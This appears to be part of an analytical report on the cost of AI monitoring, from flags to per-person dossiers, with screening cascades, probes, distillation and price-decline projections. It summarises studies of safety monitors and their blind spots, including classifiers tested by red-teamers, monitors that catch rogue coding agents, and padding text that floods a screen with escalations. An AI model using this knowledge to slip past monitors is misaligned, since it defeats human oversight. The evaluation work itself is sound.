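When messages are grouped, a model may skip some in a long list, and a message written to mislead the monitor could affect its verdicts on other messages in the group. But grouping messages by conversation also lets the monitor see what each one is replying to.

Verdicts make up a larger share of the cost for short messages than for long ones. A ten-token verdict costs as much as 50 tokens of input, which is more than twice the cost of reading a message of fewer than 25 tokens. The monitor can avoid most of that cost by listing only the messages it flags.

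### Flags, summaries and dossiers

"Reading everyone's messages" can mean very different amounts of work. A flag takes the least. It answers a fixed yes-or-no question, such as whether a message offers drugs for sale. A summary describes what a person wrote about, whether or not anything looks suspicious. A dossier combines several sources into a running file on one person, so that a message can be interpreted using a payment record or checked against a phone's location.

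The table shows estimates of what the flag, the summary and the dossier each take for one person, assuming that a person writes 1,000 tokens of text a day. For the flag or the summary, the monitor reads that text once a day with 300 tokens of instructions, then writes 10 tokens for the flag or 100 for the summary. For the dossier, it reads 6,000 tokens of new material a day: 1,000 of messages sent, 1,000 of messages received, 3,000 of transcribed phone calls and 1,000 of location and payment records. It also reads 1,000 tokens of instructions and the existing file, which it keeps to 10,000 tokens, and writes a 1,000-token update. All of these amounts are round assumptions.

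| Depth | Tokens read per person per day | Tokens written per person per day | Yearly cost, small model | Yearly cost, frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 1,300 | 10 | $0.05 | $3.90 |
| Summary | 1,300 | 100 | $0.07 | $5.30 |
| Dossier | 17,000 | 1,000 | $0.80 | $64 |

The costs are based on the list prices of Luna and Astra. A summary costs only a third more than a flag, because the monitor reads the same text for both. The dossier costs 16 times as much as the flag. Well over half of its input is the old file, which the monitor has to reread before updating it. Transcribing about 15 minutes of phone calls a day would add $16 a year at OpenAI's lowest list price.

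If the monitor rebuilt the dossier from scratch every day using all the person's messages since January, it would read 67 million tokens by the end of the year for the text alone. That is nearly 11 times as much as the dossier in the table requires for all its sources. Compiling a dossier is also the task a weak model is most likely to fail, since the evidence is spread over several records, so an operator may have to pay frontier prices for it. In a cascade, the operator would compile dossiers only on people whom a cheaper monitor had flagged.

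Monitoring one person for a year costs about five cents if the small model produces a flag, and about $64, roughly 1,300 times as much, if the frontier model produces a dossier. Checking a cost estimate therefore requires knowing what the monitor is supposed to produce.

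## Cutting the cost with cheap screening and distilled models

Most of what people write, and most of what agents do, is so plainly harmless that a model much weaker than a frontier model can rule it out. An operator can therefore use a cascade, in which a cheap monitor reads everything and passes the small share it can't rule out to a more expensive one, such as a frontier model.

### The cost of two stages

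Let *c*₁ be the price of the cheap screen per million tokens, *c*₂ the price of the strong reader and *a* the escalation rate. Every token goes through the screen, and a fraction *a* of them also goes through the strong reader, so the cost per million tokens is

> *c* = *c*₁ + *a* × *c*₂

Suppose the screen costs $0.002 per million tokens, the strong reader costs $1 per million tokens, and the screen escalates 1% of what it reads to the strong reader. The cascade then costs $0.002 + 0.01 × $1 = $0.012 per million tokens, about 1/83 as much as the strong reader alone. Reading a trillion tokens costs $12,000 instead of $1 million.

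The $1 matches the bulk rate of GPT-6.2 Sol. The $0.002 is below any list price in the previous section, but a model with about 700 million parameters would cost that much to run on a rented chip that is always busy. An operator that screens with GPT-6 Luna in bulk pays $0.05, so it saves less.

| Escalation rate | Cost with a $0.002 screen | Saving | Cost with a $0.05 screen | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
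| 0.1% | $0.003 | 333-fold | $0.051 | 20-fold |
| 1% | $0.012 | 83-fold | $0.060 | 17-fold |
| 5% | $0.052 | 19-fold | $0.100 | 10-fold |
| 25% | $0.252 | 4-fold | $0.300 | 3-fold |

The two stages cost the same when the escalation rate *a* = *c*₁ ÷ *c*₂, which is 0.2% for the $0.002 screen and 5% for Luna. Above that rate, most of the money goes on the strong reader. Below it, the screen is the larger expense, so escalating less saves little.

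The formula assumes that the strong reader reads only the escalated tokens, but a flagged message often makes sense only in the context of the surrounding conversation. If the strong reader has to read ten tokens for every one the screen escalates, the cost rises from $0.012 to $0.102 and the saving drops to about tenfold.

A third stage adds little to the cost. If Sol passes 1% of what it receives to a frontier model priced at $8 per million tokens, the frontier model reads one in every 10,000 tokens monitored, which adds $0.0008 per million tokens monitored.

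### What the screen misses

The strong reader never sees what the screen dismisses. If *r*₁ is the share of real targets that the screen passes on, and *r*₂ is the share of those that the strong reader flags, then

> Overall recall = *r*₁ × *r*₂ ≤ *r*₁

A screen that passes on 90% of targets, followed by a reader that flags 95% of those, gives an overall recall of 85.5%. Even a perfect reader could only raise recall to 90%.

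The loss can be smaller than this suggests, because the strong reader would often have missed the same targets that the screen misses. Suppose the strong reader would catch 95% of targets if it read everything, and the screen passes 90% of targets to it. The cascade then catches 85% if their misses never overlap, and 90% if the screen's misses include all of the reader's.

An operator can make the screen miss less by lowering its threshold, but the screen then escalates more harmless material. With a base rate *b* and a false alarm rate *f*₁ for the screen:

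> *a* = *b* × *r*₁ + (1 − *b*) × *f*₁

When targets are rare, nearly everything the screen escalates is harmless, so the escalation rate almost equals the screen's false alarm rate. Suppose a lower threshold raises *r*₁ from 90% to 98% and the escalation rate from 1% to 5%. The cost in the first example then rises from $0.012 to $0.052, so the extra eight points of recall cost more than three times as much as the first ninety.

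In some cascades, the screen can raise an alarm itself when it is confident and send only uncertain cases to the strong reader. This saves money on clear cases, but the strong reader doesn't check the screen's own false alarms. Recall can't exceed the share of targets that the screen either flags or escalates.

### From face detection to ad review

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a face detector that Paul Viola and Michael Jones published in 2001. The detector searched many small windows of each picture, nearly all of which contained no face. Its first stage checked only two simple patterns of light and dark, but it discarded more than half of the empty windows and kept almost every face. The full detector had 38 stages and about 6,000 patterns, but it checked only about ten patterns in the average window.

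Viola and Jones also showed why each stage must miss almost no faces. If each of ten stages keeps 99% of the faces and 30% of the empty windows, the cascade keeps 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, of the faces and 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million, of the empty windows. If each stage kept only 90% of the faces, the cascade would keep about 35% of them.

Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou applied the idea to language models in 2023 with FrugalGPT. It sends each question to a cheap model first, and a small scoring model estimates whether the answer is reliable. If the answer seems unreliable, the question goes to a more expensive model. FrugalGPT matched GPT-4, then the leading model, at up to 98% lower cost. A monitor's screen escalates items that look suspicious rather than questions that are hard for the cheap model, but the costs are calculated the same way.

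In 2024, Google engineers described a system that makes reviewing advertisements cheaper. It removes duplicates, groups similar ads, has a language model review one ad from each group, and copies the verdict to the rest. This cut the number of reviews more than a thousandfold, and the system caught about twice as many offending ads as an older one without a language model. The method depends on repetition, so it would work well on spam and newsletters but much less well on private conversations, which rarely repeat each other.

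### Distillation as a fixed cost

A screen can be an ordinary small model with a prompt, but an operator can often get better results by distilling a stronger model into one of the same size. The strong model labels a sample of messages, and the operator trains the small model to reproduce those labels. The labels can be yes-or-no verdicts or the strong model's probabilities, which also show how confident it was. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried both kinds of label when training a small detector and found little difference. They used only about a quarter of their examples, because using more did not improve the detector.

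The labels themselves are cheap. A million messages of 1,000 tokens each would cost $8,000 to label at GPT-6.2 Astra's list price, not counting the short verdicts. Engineers, human checks on the labels and testing would probably cost far more. If the whole project costs $1 million, the operator pays that once, however much the small model then reads:

> Added cost per million tokens = fixed cost ÷ millions of tokens read

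Americans speak about 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens a year. Spreading a $1 million project over that volume adds $0.0005 per million tokens, a quarter of the price of the $0.002 screen. A country of 25 million people writes only about 9 trillion tokens a year, so the same project would add $0.11 per million tokens, more than Luna's list price.

Distillation favours operators that monitor more text, because they recover its fixed cost sooner. The break-even volume, in millions of tokens, is the fixed cost divided by the saving per million tokens. An operator that replaces Luna at $0.05 per million tokens with a distilled model at $0.002 saves $0.048 per million and recovers its $1 million after about 21 trillion tokens. Monitoring everything Americans write would reach that volume in about two months. In the smaller country it would take more than two years, and by then small models will probably be cheaper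 and people may be using different words for what the monitor is looking for.

Models that anyone can download reduce this advantage. Guan and colleagues compared their own 7-billion-parameter monitor with the public 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. The two were about equally good at detecting harmful answers once the answers were complete. While answers were still being written, Qwen3Guard caught 95% of the harmful ones and their own monitor caught 58%. A small operator that wants to detect common kinds of harmful content can therefore avoid the fixed cost. It would still have to pay for a monitor that recognises, say, one smuggling ring's code words.

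Custom chips would add another fixed cost that only large operators could spread across enough use. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, describe a chip that the company Exstill designed to run small models, including a distilled safety monitor that scores about as well as the best public one. They estimate that the chip would use 690 times less energy per written token than Nvidia's B300. But Exstill has not yet made the chip, and the comparison leaves out reading, which is most of a monitor's work.

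### Why probes are nearly free

Each layer of a language model turns every token it processes into a long list of numbers, called activations. These encode much of the model's information about the text, often including whether a request is harmful. A simple probe multiplies the activations by weights learned from labelled examples and adds up the results to get a score. The model already computes the activations to write its answer, so the probe adds only this small calculation.

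Cunningham and colleagues use Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, as an example. A probe that reads 4,096 numbers from each of 46 layers needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate monitor with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, 21,000 times as many. With a probe as the screen, *c*₁ is practically zero, so the cascade costs about *a* × *c*₂.

Reusing activations doesn't work for messages between people, because no model normally processes them. The operator would have to run a model over the text to produce the activations, which is the expense a probe is supposed to avoid. The 760,000-fold saving that Guan and colleagues estimated therefore applies only when the probe uses activations from a model that is already running.

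Messages sent to a chatbot are different, because the chatbot has to read them anyway. The company also needs access to the model's internals to attach a probe. Anthropic has that access to Claude, but a firm that rents Claude through Anthropic's API doesn't.

### Probes in front of Gemini and Claude

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Their cascade treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, and as an attack if the score is above an upper one. Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the prompts in between.

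The cascade made the fewest errors when it sent 8% of prompts to Flash, which should cost about a twelfth as much as sending Flash everything. Kramár and colleagues' figure of one fiftieth is for a cheaper setting that still makes fewer errors than Flash alone. Since the probe costs almost nothing to run, this setting must send only about 2% of the text to Flash. Sending more lowers the error rate further, until the cascade reaches its best setting at 8% of prompts.

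In an appendix, Kramár and colleagues say the best setting sends about 3% of prompts to Flash, not 8%, and they don't explain the difference. That setting could therefore cost anywhere from a thirty-third to a twelfth as much as Flash. The margins of error for most settings overlap, so the evidence that the cascade is much cheaper than Flash is stronger than the evidence that it is more accurate.

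The overall error rate also obscures large gaps in recall, because it counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The probe alone scored 2.6% and Flash 2.0%, but the probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several messages, while Flash missed 14%. When another model had disguised the attacks as stories, the probe missed 42% and Flash 21%. For attacks in very long prompts, the probe missed only 3% and Flash 6%, although an older probe design trained on the same data missed 88%. If the probe confidently classifies an attack as harmless, the prompt isn't sent to Flash, so the mistake isn't corrected.

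Anthropic's cascade looks for conversations about making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version of the system had no cascade and increased computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham and colleagues then built two cascades, whose results are a good test of the cost formula.

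In the earlier cascade, the screen was a small language model that cost a third as much to run as the second stage and escalated about 10% of traffic. Taking the second stage's cost as 1, the formula gives a total of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The screen accounts for 77% of that, matching the share Cunningham and colleagues report, and its expense makes the cascade only 2.3 times cheaper than running the second stage on everything. Their later cascade used a probe as the screen and escalated 5.5% of traffic. The formula gives a cost of 0.055, about 7.9 times less than the earlier cascade, and they report a reduction of roughly 8 times.

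The 3.5% overhead that Cunningham and colleagues list for the final system is a share of what the first version's monitors cost. Those monitors added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude, so the final system adds about 1% (3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%). This figure is approximate because they rebuilt the first version for the comparison. How much overhead a developer accepts is partly a policy choice, but an added cost of about 1% is a weak reason to leave traffic unmonitored.

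In a trial on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the final system would have refused 0.05% of queries. Nearly all queries are harmless, so its false alarm rate can't have been much above that.

The cascade also showed no sign of lost recall. Testers spent about 1,700 hours trying to get past it and found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. They had found two in 226,000 attempts against a single large monitor that read everything. These counts are too small to show that the cascade is better. It may hold up well partly because it averages the probe's score with the second stage's score on escalated conversations. The probe and the language model tend to make different mistakes, so each can correct some of the other's.

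### Screens made of rules

Many operators already have fixed rules that look for suspicious strings of text, and screening with these costs even less than using a small model. Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, tested this kind of screening on transcripts of coding agents, some of which go rogue partway through a task. Their cascade first checks each step against 847 text patterns. If the result is confident either way, it stands. Otherwise OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini reads the step.

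The language model read only the 25.8% of steps that the rules didn't settle, which cut the cost per thousand steps from $0.30 to about $0.08. The escalation rate rose only from 25.1% to 26.9% as the share of rogue transcripts increased from 1% to 20%.

On a separate set of 216 transcripts, which Felicia and colleagues had not used to develop the rules, the saving came at a high price:

| Monitor | Rogue agents caught | False alarms on harmless tasks |
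|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 86% | 78% |
| Cascade | 76% | 44% |
| Language model alone | 95% | 6% |

The cascade did worse than the language model on both counts because the rules often gave wrong answers with high confidence. At these rates, for every thousand steps (about 80 tasks of average length), an operator would save 22 cents and get about 30 more false alarms, each of which somebody may have to check.

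The size of the penalty is uncertain, because language models wrote all the transcripts and the results vary a lot between sets. On the larger development set, the language model alone raised more false alarms than the cascade (36% against 26%). Felicia and colleagues consider the separate set fairer, because its tasks came from incidents that weren't used to write the rules.

Falling prices also weaken the case for a crude screen. GPT-4.1-mini cost $0.40 per million input tokens when OpenAI released it in 2025, and Luna costs a quarter of that. With Luna as the reader, the screen would save only about 6 cents per thousand steps, and its rules would still miss the same rogue agents.

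### Attacks the screen has never seen

A trained screen learns from known examples, but an operator may care most about new ones. Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, measured how well screens detect unfamiliar kinds of attack on a website. They trained detectors on six of seven families of attack and tested them on the one left out, repeating this for each family.

They also tested Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026 that reads a request and returns the probability that it is an attack. Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens, and each request takes about 609 tokens, including the questions put to the model. At a service that receives ten million requests a day, screening them all with Jev would cost about $93,000 a year. Requests that Jev flags as suspicious would go to a slower, more careful reviewer.

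Kisielewicz and colleagues then put cheaper screens in front of Jev, so it read only the most suspicious 20% of traffic. The table shows the results for path traversal, in which an attacker tries to reach files outside the website's folders. Every arrangement could send about 5% of harmless requests to the final reviewer. The yearly costs exclude the first screen, which can run on the operator's own machines.

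| First screen | Yearly cost of Jev | Path traversal attacks that reach the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| None | $93,000 | 99% |
| Public set of security rules | $19,000 | 97% |
| ModernBERT, a small language model | $19,000 | 79% |
| Model that counts short strings of characters | $19,000 | 19% |

All three screens save about $75,000 a year, so an operator couldn't tell from the cost figures that one of them misses four fifths of the attacks. These attacks aren't especially hard to spot. When Kisielewicz and colleagues included path traversal in ModernBERT's training, the model on its own escalated 99.8% of the same requests, compared with only 55% when they left it out. Jev may have had an advantage here, because its training data, which its maker hasn't disclosed, could include these well-known attacks.

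The rules, which look like the best screen in the table, missed many attacks that exploit recently discovered flaws. On 423 such attacks, the cascade with the rules caught 73%, while Jev alone caught 98%. The cascade caught only 29% of those that bypass a login. Requests that bypass a login often look like ordinary use, and most matched no rule. An operator that tests its screen on only one kind of target can therefore badly overestimate the cascade's recall.

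The people being monitored can also raise the escalation rate, and so the cost. When Kisielewicz and colleagues added about 3,000 characters of meaningless text to harmless requests, Jev escalated 43% of them instead of 5%. Clef, a competing model, escalated 97% instead of 4%. In the example at the start of this section, an escalation rate of 97% would raise the cost from $0.012 to $0.97 per million tokens, nearly the price of having the strong reader read everything. The operator can limit the cost by capping escalations, but the strong reader will then miss any real targets that the cap excludes.

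## Projecting the price forward

The costs given so far use late-2026 prices, and prices are falling. An operator that can't afford to read everything today can use two numbers to estimate when it will be able to: the ratio of the cost to its budget, and the annual price factor *g*. The price of a fixed level of ability is divided by *g* each year. If *g* is 5, reading that costs $100 now will cost $20 in a year and $4 in two years. Published estimates of *g* run from less than 2 to 900, so the hard part is deciding which applies to a monitor.

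### The price of a fixed level of ability

Suppliers rarely change the price of a model once it is on sale. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, followed the models sold on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026 and found that the list price of a closed model changed in fewer than 5% of months. Prices fall mainly because new models do the work of older ones for less, so an operator may have to switch models to benefit. Each switch means measuring recall and setting thresholds again. Operators often have to switch anyway, because developers typically stop serving a model after sixteen months.

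To compare prices across models, researchers hold ability fixed with a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. They choose a score, such as 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, and find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that OpenAI's o3 reached that score in early 2025 for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached it for 0.04 cents. The price fell 725-fold, or more than 80-fold a year, which is one of the most dramatic declines and faster than is typical.

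The cost of a question is the price per token times the number of tokens used, and the two can move in opposite directions. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, compares two models that scored about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. The number of tokens fell almost ninefold but the cost only threefold, so each token had become nearly three times as expensive. The whole saving came from using fewer tokens, so a monitor that already writes only a short verdict would not have benefited.

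For a monitor, the relevant *g* is the yearly fall in the input price of the cheapest model that detects the target well enough. No published estimate measures exactly that.

### Why the estimates differ

The largest figures come from Epoch AI's 2025 analysis, by Ben Cottier and colleagues. They tracked the token price of the cheapest model to reach various scores, using prices from April 2023 onwards, and found that it fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. A later post on the forum LessWrong, *inference costs for hard coding tasks halve*, converts this to a halving every 1.2 to 3.8 months. Epoch AI now considers the analysis poor evidence on the cost of a given ability, because it ignores the extra tokens that reasoning models write. Contamination could also distort the results, because a cheap model may score well without having the ability if test questions have leaked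 into its training data.

The LessWrong post shows that such rates can depend heavily on the fitting method. On the coding benchmark Aider Polyglot, three ways of fitting a line to the same data give halving times of 2.43, 1.41 and 1.03 months, which correspond to prices falling by factors of about 31, 365 and 3,200 a year.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, got much lower figures by counting tokens as well as prices. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price on archived web pages from April 2024 to November 2025. They fitted a trend to the logarithm of this cost, controlling for score and leaving out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both cost and score. The cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7 on AIME, a mathematics test. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software,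 the estimated factor was 4.7, but it rests on 13 data points and its 90% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so costs on that benchmark could have been rising.

Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as 5 to 10 times a year. They think their estimate differs from Epoch's 2025 figures because they counted tokens, had nearly ten times as many models per benchmark, and started later, after what may have been an unusually fast early period.

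Epoch returned to the question in September 2026 with *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), which measured the cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill since 2023. The cost fell about 47% a quarter, which leaves 0.53⁴, or 8%, of the original cost after a year, so *g* is about 13. Roodman and Bye report that costs fell by a factor of 7 to 10 a year for the games and 16 to 19 for mathematics. Costs fell unevenly. On FrontierMath, they changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in the middle of 2026, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026).

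Two other studies cover the whole market instead of the cheapest model at each score. Both use hedonic price indices, which statisticians also use for computers. The researchers estimate each model's ability from many benchmarks, then calculate how the price of a given ability changes from month to month. Zhang and colleagues find that quality-adjusted prices fall by about 70% a year, a *g* of 3.3. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a fall of 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, a *g* of about 1.7. Half of the total fall came in February and September 2025, when cheap new models entered the index, and the index didn't fall at all from January to July 2026.

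Zhu's figure also depends on which benchmarks are included. Dropping six that show signs of contamination barely changed the ranking of models, but it sharply reduced the rate of decline under two of the three statistical treatments. The index depends on the size of the gaps between models as well as their ranking, and the suspect benchmarks had widened those gaps.

| Estimate | Period | What it measures | *g* |
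|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier and colleagues (Epoch AI) | April 2023 to early 2025 | Lowest token price for a given score | 9 to 900 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | Cost of running a benchmark at a given score | 5 to 10 |
| Roodman | Since 2023 | Lowest cost for a given score | 13 |
| Zhang and colleagues | February 2024 to October 2026 | Token price at a given ability, one marketplace | 3.3 |
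| Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | Token price at a given ability, whole market | 1.7 (1.1 to 2.4) |

An operator can buy the cheapest adequate model, so Zhu's figure is probably too low for monitoring. The figure of 13 is probably too high, because part of it comes from models that need less reasoning to answer a question. List prices, unadjusted for model ability, have dropped at a rate between the two. Du finds that the median input price went from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, a drop of roughly fourfold a year.

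The rate at which prices fall depends as much on how new the ability is as on the choice of study. According to Roodman and Bye, the cost of a given score falls by a factor of 75 a year when a model first reaches it and by a factor of 4.7 a year two years later. Gundlach and colleagues see a similar pattern by difficulty, with costs falling by a factor of 31 a year for the highest band of GPQA scores and 1.7 for the lowest. Language models have long been able to recognise an offer of drugs in a text message easily, so a *g* of 2 to 5 seems reasonable for a screen. Compiling a dossier from scattered records may need an ability that only recent models have, so the price of doing it could fall tenfold a year for a while.

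### The threshold-date formula

If monitoring costs *C* a year now and the volume stays the same, it will cost *C* ÷ *gᵗ* after *t* years. Setting that equal to the budget *B* and solving for *t* gives

> Years until affordable = ln(*C* ÷ *B*) ÷ ln(*g*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table gives the result in years for several gaps between cost and budget.

| *g* | 10-fold gap | 100-fold gap | 1,000-fold gap | 10,000-fold gap |
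|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 4.3 | 8.7 | 13.0 | 17.4 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 13 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.6 |

Uncertainty about *g* matters more when the gap is wide. With a tenfold gap, the dates for *g* = 3 and *g* = 13 are 1.2 years apart, and each further factor of ten adds 1.2 years to that difference. Using the confidence interval that Gundlach and colleagues give for GPQA Diamond, 2.4 to 11.5, a hundredfold gap would close in 1.9 to 5.1 years and a ten-thousandfold gap in 3.8 to 10.3 years.

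Most of the uncertainty in the date comes from low values of *g*. For a hundredfold gap, raising *g* from 10 to 13 brings the date forward by about ten weeks, while raising it from 1.7 to 3 brings it forward by four and a half years. The date therefore depends far more on whether the flat first half of 2026 that Zhu reports was a pause or the start of a slowdown than on which of Epoch's and Gundlach and colleagues' headline figures is closer to the truth.

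A single *g* also doesn't account for prices falling more slowly as an ability ages. Suppose the yearly rate of price decline falls steadily over two years from Roodman and Bye's starting rate to their later one. A newly reached ability would then become a hundred times cheaper in about 1.4 years. For a two-year-old ability, the same price drop would take 3 years at the later rate, or longer if the decline keeps slowing. Applying the 13-fold yearly average would give 1.8 years for both.

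The formula needs two adjustments. If the volume grows by a factor *v* each year, *g* ÷ *v* replaces *g*. For an operator whose cameras double their output every year, a *g* of 5 shrinks to 2.5, and a hundredfold gap takes 5 years to close instead of 2.9. The budget must also exclude the cost of engineers, secure computers and following up alarms. In the FinCEN example those costs came to $3.4 million, so an agency with $3 million would never reach the threshold, even if reading were free.

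### Causes of the decline

Gundlach and colleagues separate the causes by comparing open-weight models with the whole market. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so its sellers can't charge much more than it costs to run, and its price should follow the technology. Dividing the fall in open-weight prices by the fall in hardware costs, which they put at 30% a year, leaves the part due to better algorithms. Whatever the whole market gained beyond the open-weight models is a rough measure of competition squeezing suppliers' margins. Their figures give these yearly factors, which multiply to the total:

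| Cause | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Shrinking margins | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Total | 5.3 | 11.7 |

Shrinking margins are the least durable cause of falling prices, because a supplier can cut its price to cost only once. The fivefold cut to GPT-5.6 Luna's price in July 2026 can't happen again unless the model becomes much cheaper to run. Shrinking margins explain most of the difference between the two benchmarks. Without their effect, *g* is about 4.6 on GPQA Diamond and 4.7 on AIME. Prices can also rise when cheap platforms stop offering old models. Gundlach and colleagues left out these increases, but an operator tied to one of those models would have had to pay them.

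Hardware should keep improving, but slowly. If it were the only remaining cause of falling prices, closing a hundredfold gap would take about 13 years. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Both figures include growth in the number of chips, so neither measures a fall in price. Agent capacity grew faster largely because of faster memory and better connections between chips. These speed up a model's writing more than its reading, so a monitor that mostly reads will benefit less.

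Algorithmic progress is the largest cause of falling prices and the hardest to project. It includes better training data, better model designs, and software that uses the chip more efficiently. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates of this progress into a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. The four estimates differ by an order of magnitude, and the lowest, about 1.1, comes from retraining older designs with and without particular innovations. Between 2012 and 2023, most of the gain in training efficiency came from changes that help only large models. This evidence is about training models rather than running them, but it is a reason to doubt that the small models used as screens improve as fast as the large ones.

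Small models gain from distillation instead. Gundlach and colleagues count distillation as part of algorithms, and nobody has measured its contribution separately. The effect looks large, since the best open-weight models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. An operator that downloads such a model can keep using it even if suppliers later raise their prices or withdraw their models.

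But Epoch AI expects distillation to reach limits, because below some size a model probably can't have strong general abilities however it is trained. Heavily distilled models also tend to be brittle and to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere, so part of the measured fall in price may not carry over to real work. An operator would see lower recall on targets that don't resemble the training examples.

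### Rising costs at the frontier

Any fixed level of ability gets cheaper over time, but the best available ability has become more expensive to use. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the top-scoring model on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, based on only five to seven record-setting results per benchmark. Both trends can hold at once. If the price of inference falls tenfold but a slightly higher score takes a hundred times as much inference, the best score costs ten times as much as before. Higher spending per question accompanied about half of the progress on GPQA Diamond, and much less of the progress on AIME and SWE-bench Verified.

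The list price of a frontier token hasn't risen in the same way. OpenAI charges about half as much per input token for GPT-6.2 Astra as it did for o1 in late 2024. Much of the extra cost comes from longer reasoning, which a monitor can often do without. The trend matters more to an operator whose monitor must be as capable as the newest agents it watches. That operator needs a level of ability that rises every few months, so the yearly price factor could be below 1, and the formula would then give no date.

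The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that high inference costs will last. According to Epoch AI's summary of his argument, developers increasingly improve models by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeded. Ord argues that this works mainly by teaching models to use longer outputs well, so users must pay for those outputs to get the benefit. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but each use incurs its own inference cost.

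Ord's second claim is that reinforcement learning itself gives poor returns. He bases this mainly on two charts of AIME scores that OpenAI published with o1. In one, using 100 times as much computing power to answer raises the score from about 20% to 80%. In the other, using 100 times as much for training raises it from about 33% to 66%. Each 100-fold increase in training therefore gives roughly half the gain, so going from 20% to 80% would take two such increases, or 10,000 times as much computing power.

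Epoch AI accepts that harder tasks often require longer outputs but doubts that those tasks stay expensive. Ord's evidence on costs came from models that were the best available when released, so it doesn't show how much cheaper the same ability later became. If an AI can first do a task for $50,000 and costs fall tenfold a year, the task will cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI also considers the 10,000 figure uncertain, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the charts' horizontal axes and newer training methods may give better returns.

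Epoch AI's reply is convincing for a monitor with a fixed job. A government that wants to find drug offers in text messages doesn't need a more capable model each year, so it can wait for the price to fall. Ord's argument is stronger when the monitor has to keep up with improving AI agents, since each new generation may require a new and expensive monitor. Even then, his argument is about the cost of long outputs, while most of a monitor's cost comes from reading input.

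### Energy and the physical floor

Every calculation uses energy, which puts a physical lower limit on the cost of running a given model. Manohararajah and Thangarasa, whose unbuilt Exstill chip came up earlier, simulated an arithmetic circuit in detail and found that one multiplication plus one addition used 246 femtojoules (quadrillionths of a joule). Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, needs about 3.6 billion of these pairs to write one token when the text so far is 16,000 tokens long, so the arithmetic uses 0.89 millijoules per token.

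Nvidia's B300, one of the best current chips, used 994 millijoules per token when serving one user and 347 when serving sixteen, the most efficient setting tested. Even 347 millijoules is 391 times the floor. Nearly all the energy goes to moving data to and from memory and to the overhead of hardware and software that can run any model.

Manohararajah and Thangarasa, who made these measurements, are selling a chip as the remedy. They concede that hand-tuned software would roughly halve its advantage. They also tested the B300 with at most sixteen users, but an operator working through stored messages could process far more at once. Finally, the figures cover only writing text, and a chip wastes much less energy on moving data when it reads.

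The H100 in the earlier example reads 25,000 tokens a second with an 8-billion-parameter model. At about 700 watts, it uses 28 millijoules per token. At the floor of 246 femtojoules per operation, multiplying by every parameter once would take about 2 millijoules. By this rough calculation, the chip uses around 14 times the floor when reading, so better hardware can save a monitor far less energy than the figure of 391 suggests.

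Energy doesn't yet limit the price. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, those 28 millijoules come to less than a tenth of a cent per million tokens, while renting the chip costs 2.2 cents. Electricity for the arithmetic alone would cost about 1/400 as much as the rental. The price of running this model would reach that floor in 2.6 years if it fell tenfold a year, or in 5.5 years if it fell threefold a year.

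Any further fall would have to come from doing the same job with less arithmetic, which is possible because the floor depends on the model used for the job. Manohararajah and Thangarasa redesigned the model together with the chip and cut the energy used for arithmetic from 0.89 to 0.29 millijoules per generated token, at the same measured quality. A monitor that only has to answer one narrow question could probably use even less.

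## When monitoring a whole population becomes affordable

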